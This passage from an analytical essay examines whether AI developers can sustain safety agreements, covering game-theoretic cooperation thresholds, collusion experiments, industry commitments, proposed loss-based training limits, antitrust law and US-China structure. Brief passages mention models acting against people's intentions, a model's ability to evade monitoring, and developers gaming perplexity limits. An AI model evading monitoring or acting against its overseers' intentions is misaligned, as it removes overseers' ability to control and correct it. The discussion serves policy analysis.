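Rivals may not catch a cheat at all. If they have a chance q of discovering the cheating in each round, and the cheat keeps the whole gain until then, the condition becomes:

δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + q)

A prize that ends the game is a more serious problem. A developer with far better AI than anyone else might no longer care whether its rivals cooperate. If cheating has a chance w of producing such a permanent win, cooperation requires:

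δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − w)

If w, the chance that cheating lets a developer win for good, is 1/n or higher, n equal developers cannot cooperate, however much they value the future. That threshold is one in three for three developers and one in ten for ten.

| Equal developers | Rivals always catch a cheat after one round | Rivals have a 50% chance of catching a cheat each round | Cheating has a 10% chance of a permanent win |
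|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.96 | impossible |

An agreement can be harder to sustain when developers are unequal. A developer that gets a share s of the gains from cooperation needs to put a weight of at least 1 − s on future gains. With shares of 45, 45 and 10 percent, the smallest developer needs a weight of 0.9, the same as each of ten equal developers would need. This assumes it could take the whole market by cheating. If it could only double its share to 20 percent, a weight of 0.5 would be enough. A small developer with a weak model is therefore less of a threat to an agreement than one with a first-rate model.

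Outsiders have a similar effect to extra members. Suppose three developers hold back, which lets outsiders take 40 percent of the market, and any of the three could win the whole market by cheating. Each earns 20 percent by cooperating, so each needs a weight of 0.8, the same as each of five equal developers would need with no outsiders.

These conditions leave out the main reason to agree on safety, which is that a developer that cheats may suffer from the accident it causes. If cheating has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the gain, ten developers would cooperate if they gave the future a weight of at least 0.8, instead of 0.9. Two developers would cooperate even if they cared nothing about the future. But this helps only if the developers believe the danger is real.

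### Two, three, four and five firms in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments give similar results, with a sharp change at around three firms. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones with two to five firms under otherwise similar conditions. Participants played firms in a Cournot market, the model we used earlier to explain how subsidies add firms.

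In that earlier example, a cartel would produce half the quantity that pushes the price down to cost. If each firm instead maximizes its own profit given what the others produce, two firms together produce 67 percent of that quantity, three produce 75 percent and five produce 83 percent. Experimenters can therefore measure cooperation by how far total output falls below these levels.

Huck and colleagues found some collusion in markets with two firms. In markets with three, total output was typically close to what theory predicts without cooperation. Groups of four or five firms never colluded, and some produced nearly enough to push the price down to cost.

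Later experiments mostly had similar results. According to the literature review in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Roux and Thöni replicated the difference between two firms and four in 2015. Fonseca and colleagues found in 2018 that output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and then to two. Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not statistically significant when the participants were managers.

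Oechssler, Roomets and Roth strengthened the result for four firms by running experimental markets for 1,200 rounds. Markets with two firms slowly became collusive, as in an earlier study, but none with four firms became permanently collusive.

Most of these participants could not talk to one another, as the heads of AI companies constantly do. Fonseca and Normann found in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012) that communication raised profits for any number of firms, and most in medium-sized groups. Talking could therefore let four or five developers reach an agreement they would not have reached silently. The experiments also involved small sums and no chance of a permanent win, so they are better evidence about where cooperation starts to fail than about how often AI developers would cooperate.

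### How do precautions differ from prices?

Cheating on a safety agreement is harder to detect than cheating on a price agreement. A firm that breaks a price agreement has to offer customers a lower price, so its rivals often find out. A developer can skip a safety test without telling anyone, and if its next model arrives sooner or performs better, rivals cannot easily tell whether it cheated or found a better method.

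Punishing a developer that breaks a safety agreement is also harder than punishing a firm that breaks a price agreement. Firms can answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which at least benefits their customers. If developers answered a broken safety promise by dropping their own precautions, they would increase the danger to everyone, including themselves, so a threat to do this is less believable than a threat to cut prices.

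Some precautions, however, benefit a developer whatever its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that other companies then took more interest in those practices. This kind of competition needs no agreement and could work with any number of developers, but it is unlikely to make anyone give up a large lead. Amodei also acknowledges that staying ahead, which gives Anthropic more influence, speeds up the whole field.

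### What have developers promised each other?

The record so far includes broad agreements that ask little and narrower ones that ask somewhat more:

| Agreement | Participants | Main promise | Was it kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | four American companies, later six | share safety research and good practice | largely, but it requires little sacrifice |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose risks they cannot control | about 12 had published a framework by the end of 2025 |
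| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | test models, protect data and be more open about safety | little public evidence |
| White House accord, September 2026 | six American companies | internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by company boards | too early to tell |
| Statement on cryptography, December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | withhold dangerous methods and upgrade their own security | too early to tell |

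Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has helped members agree on terms and methods. One of its technical reports describes tests in which novices try to carry out steps of a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help. The report also explains how developers can decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without strong safeguards. But members do not have to use the same limits, so none gives up much by taking part.

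Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they chose themselves. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, which made this one of the few agreements to include both American and Chinese developers. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance did not sign. No outside body could penalise a company that missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing its limits.

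DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign the Chinese commitments organised by an industry alliance. These cover safety testing before release and research on advanced risks, but they set no common danger level at which a developer has to stop. Chinese developers received low grades in the 2025 AI Safety Index, which suggests that outsiders could see little change.

All five American developers on the loose list signed the White House accord, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

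The cryptography statement had only two participants and called for specific actions. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first and would not publish their methods. Both also brought forward their own switch to newer encryption to the first half of 2027.

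This fits the idea that two developers can cooperate more easily than 20, but it is weak evidence. The two companies had made similar discoveries at about the same time, and neither had to slow its AI research. Publishing the methods would also have brought either company much blame and little profit.

### Can developers agree on a limit for training?

A shared limit on training would be a much more demanding agreement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026, based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The usual measure is loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

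Pachocki expected powerful new capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would set limits based on perplexity and other measures. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for current methods of monitoring models' written reasoning.

However, loss figures are not comparable between developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage, but one splits it into 50 tokens and the other into 100, their losses per token are 2 and 1. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this part of the problem.

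Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

- Loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 for overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
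- A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
- Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan proposes also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would make cheating harder but give developers more measures to argue about.

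Replies to the two proposals have mostly asked for broader measures. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that how much of the development work AI does, and how well people can monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as performance. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) replied to OpenAI in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, two days before Kaplan did. They support a limit on loss but prefer other ways to slow down, and they want a third party to judge whether developers comply.

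They show how easily a developer could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on normal text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice something so crude, but might struggle to decide whether an unusual training method was a trick or a real improvement. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better methods without using them. If the agreement then broke down, one developer could use all of these methods at once and jump ahead, and the prospect of such a lead makes cheating attractive.

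Another option is to limit how developers use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log all their computing and publish audited totals. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a developer's computing to 20 percent. They say the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if developers tried hard to cheat.

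Anthropic has begun to publish similar information. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

Outside evaluators cannot always share their findings with a developer's rivals. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. A rival would have to trust METR, and a Chinese rival might not. Fewer developers would mean fewer inspections but would not solve this problem.

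### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn price-fixing but judge most other agreements by their effects on competition, a test called the rule of reason. Sharing safety test results is probably legal, but agreeing to delay a better product is much riskier because quality is one of the main things AI developers compete on.

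Antitrust law may prohibit an agreement between competitors even if they made it for safety reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

AI developers already face an antitrust lawsuit over calls to slow down. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

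Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint uses only public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

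There was little sign of a slowdown in the following weeks. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding makes it harder for the plaintiffs to show harm, but also suggests that the public statements did not bind anyone.

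The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they propose another way to organise safety talks.

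Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption from antitrust law but would welcome guidance. At a company's request, the Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it plans to challenge a proposed agreement. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse to restrict competition. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because this could invite many other exceptions.

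Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results and warnings about dangerous capabilities. Congress has also created a narrow antitrust exemption before, in a 2015 law that covers companies sharing information about cyber threats. But companies that agreed to a joint limit on training would have good reason to want either an exemption or a law that requires the limit, because a letter from the Justice Department would not stop private lawsuits.

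*AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Hua and Belfield, examines the same conflict under European law and argues that developers can lower the legal risk by designing their cooperation carefully. European law can allow an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The last condition becomes harder to meet as developers leave the market, because an agreement among three developers leaves nine competitors outside it when there are 12 in total, but none when there are only three.

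Chinese AI developers also could not assume that an agreement to slow down would be legal without official approval. In January 2026, China's antitrust regulator stopped polysilicon producers from coordinating output, even though the government wanted their price war to end.

A law that sets the same limits for everyone would avoid most of these problems. Amodei proposes one with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules on the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between the two waits suggests how much more restraint even a willing developer would accept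 if its rivals had to do the same.

### Ten developers, five or two?

The two countries could end up with very different numbers of developers:

| | Five in each country | Two or three in each | One national champion in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the future needed | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Pairs of developers | 45 | 6 to 15 | 1 |
| Who would make the agreement | mostly governments, through laws | companies at home, governments abroad | the two governments |
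| Obstacle from competition law | large for private agreements | larger, since few competitors remain outside | small at home |
| Main weakness | somebody is likely to cheat or stay out | a private agreement looks like a cartel | one broken promise ends the agreement |

With ten developers, a private agreement would probably fail. The condition for cooperation is hard to meet, and collusion in laboratory markets broke down before the number of firms reached five. A law could still work, because a developer that breaks it faces penalties even if its rivals never retaliate. Under a law, more developers would matter mainly because each government would have more companies to inspect.

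With two or three developers in each country, companies in the same country could agree on precautions more easily. Governments could then negotiate with each other and enforce the result on a few companies. If one developer broke the rules, its government could restrict it and still have another at the frontier. This is probably the best of the three structures for safety agreements, as long as governments provide legal cover and enforce the agreements.

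The formula fits worst when each country has one champion, which is the case where it makes agreement look easiest. An agreement would then be between governments, which care about military power as well as profit and may fear that the other side could win permanently. If cheating gave either side a 50 percent chance of a permanent win, no amount of patience would sustain cooperation. Each government would also be inspecting a company its own security depended on, and might prefer not to find a violation.

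Rival governments can reach such agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 that banned a class of missiles and allowed each side to inspect the other's sites. It lasted until 2019. But inspectors would find it harder to count improvements to training methods than missiles.

The United States and China have taken a smaller step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after a state visit in September 2026. Amodei welcomes the hotline and wants further cooperation on safety, but also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips. The controls make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up during an American slowdown, but they also give the Chinese government less reason to trust an American offer to slow down.

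### How long can the leaders hold back?

The developers just behind the leaders limit what the leaders can agree to. If the leaders stopped improving and the followers kept their pace, the best open-weight models would catch up in about four months according to Epoch AI's index, or eight to ten months according to private tests. If the leaders halved their pace instead, catching up would take twice as long.

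Followers would probably take longer than four months to catch up, because they learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up only part of that lead. A single 90-day wait would also fit within it, but delaying two generations of models in a row would take about six months, which is longer than the lead.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. They disagree about how much time safety research needs, but on either view a longer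 slowdown would have to include China.

Open-weight models create a separate problem, because nobody can recall them after release. If three leading developers agree to make their models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the agreement protects the public only until someone publishes an equally capable model without that safeguard. Users can also remove safeguards from a model they run themselves. Their agreement can therefore give others time to prepare, but it can't keep a capability out of reach permanently.

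The cryptography statement was meant to help organisations prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish changing their own encryption by the end of June 2027, less than seven months after the statement. That leaves a little time to spare if followers need eight to ten months to reach the same ability, but not if they need only four. The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, so the real lead may be longer. Many other organisations will need more time to change their encryption.

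An agreement could start with only the developers above a certain level of capability and add followers as they reach it. That would spare developers such as StepFun the cost of heavy audits while their models are far behind. The number of parties to the agreement could then grow even as the total number of developers fell, because followers would have to join just as they became able to undermine it.
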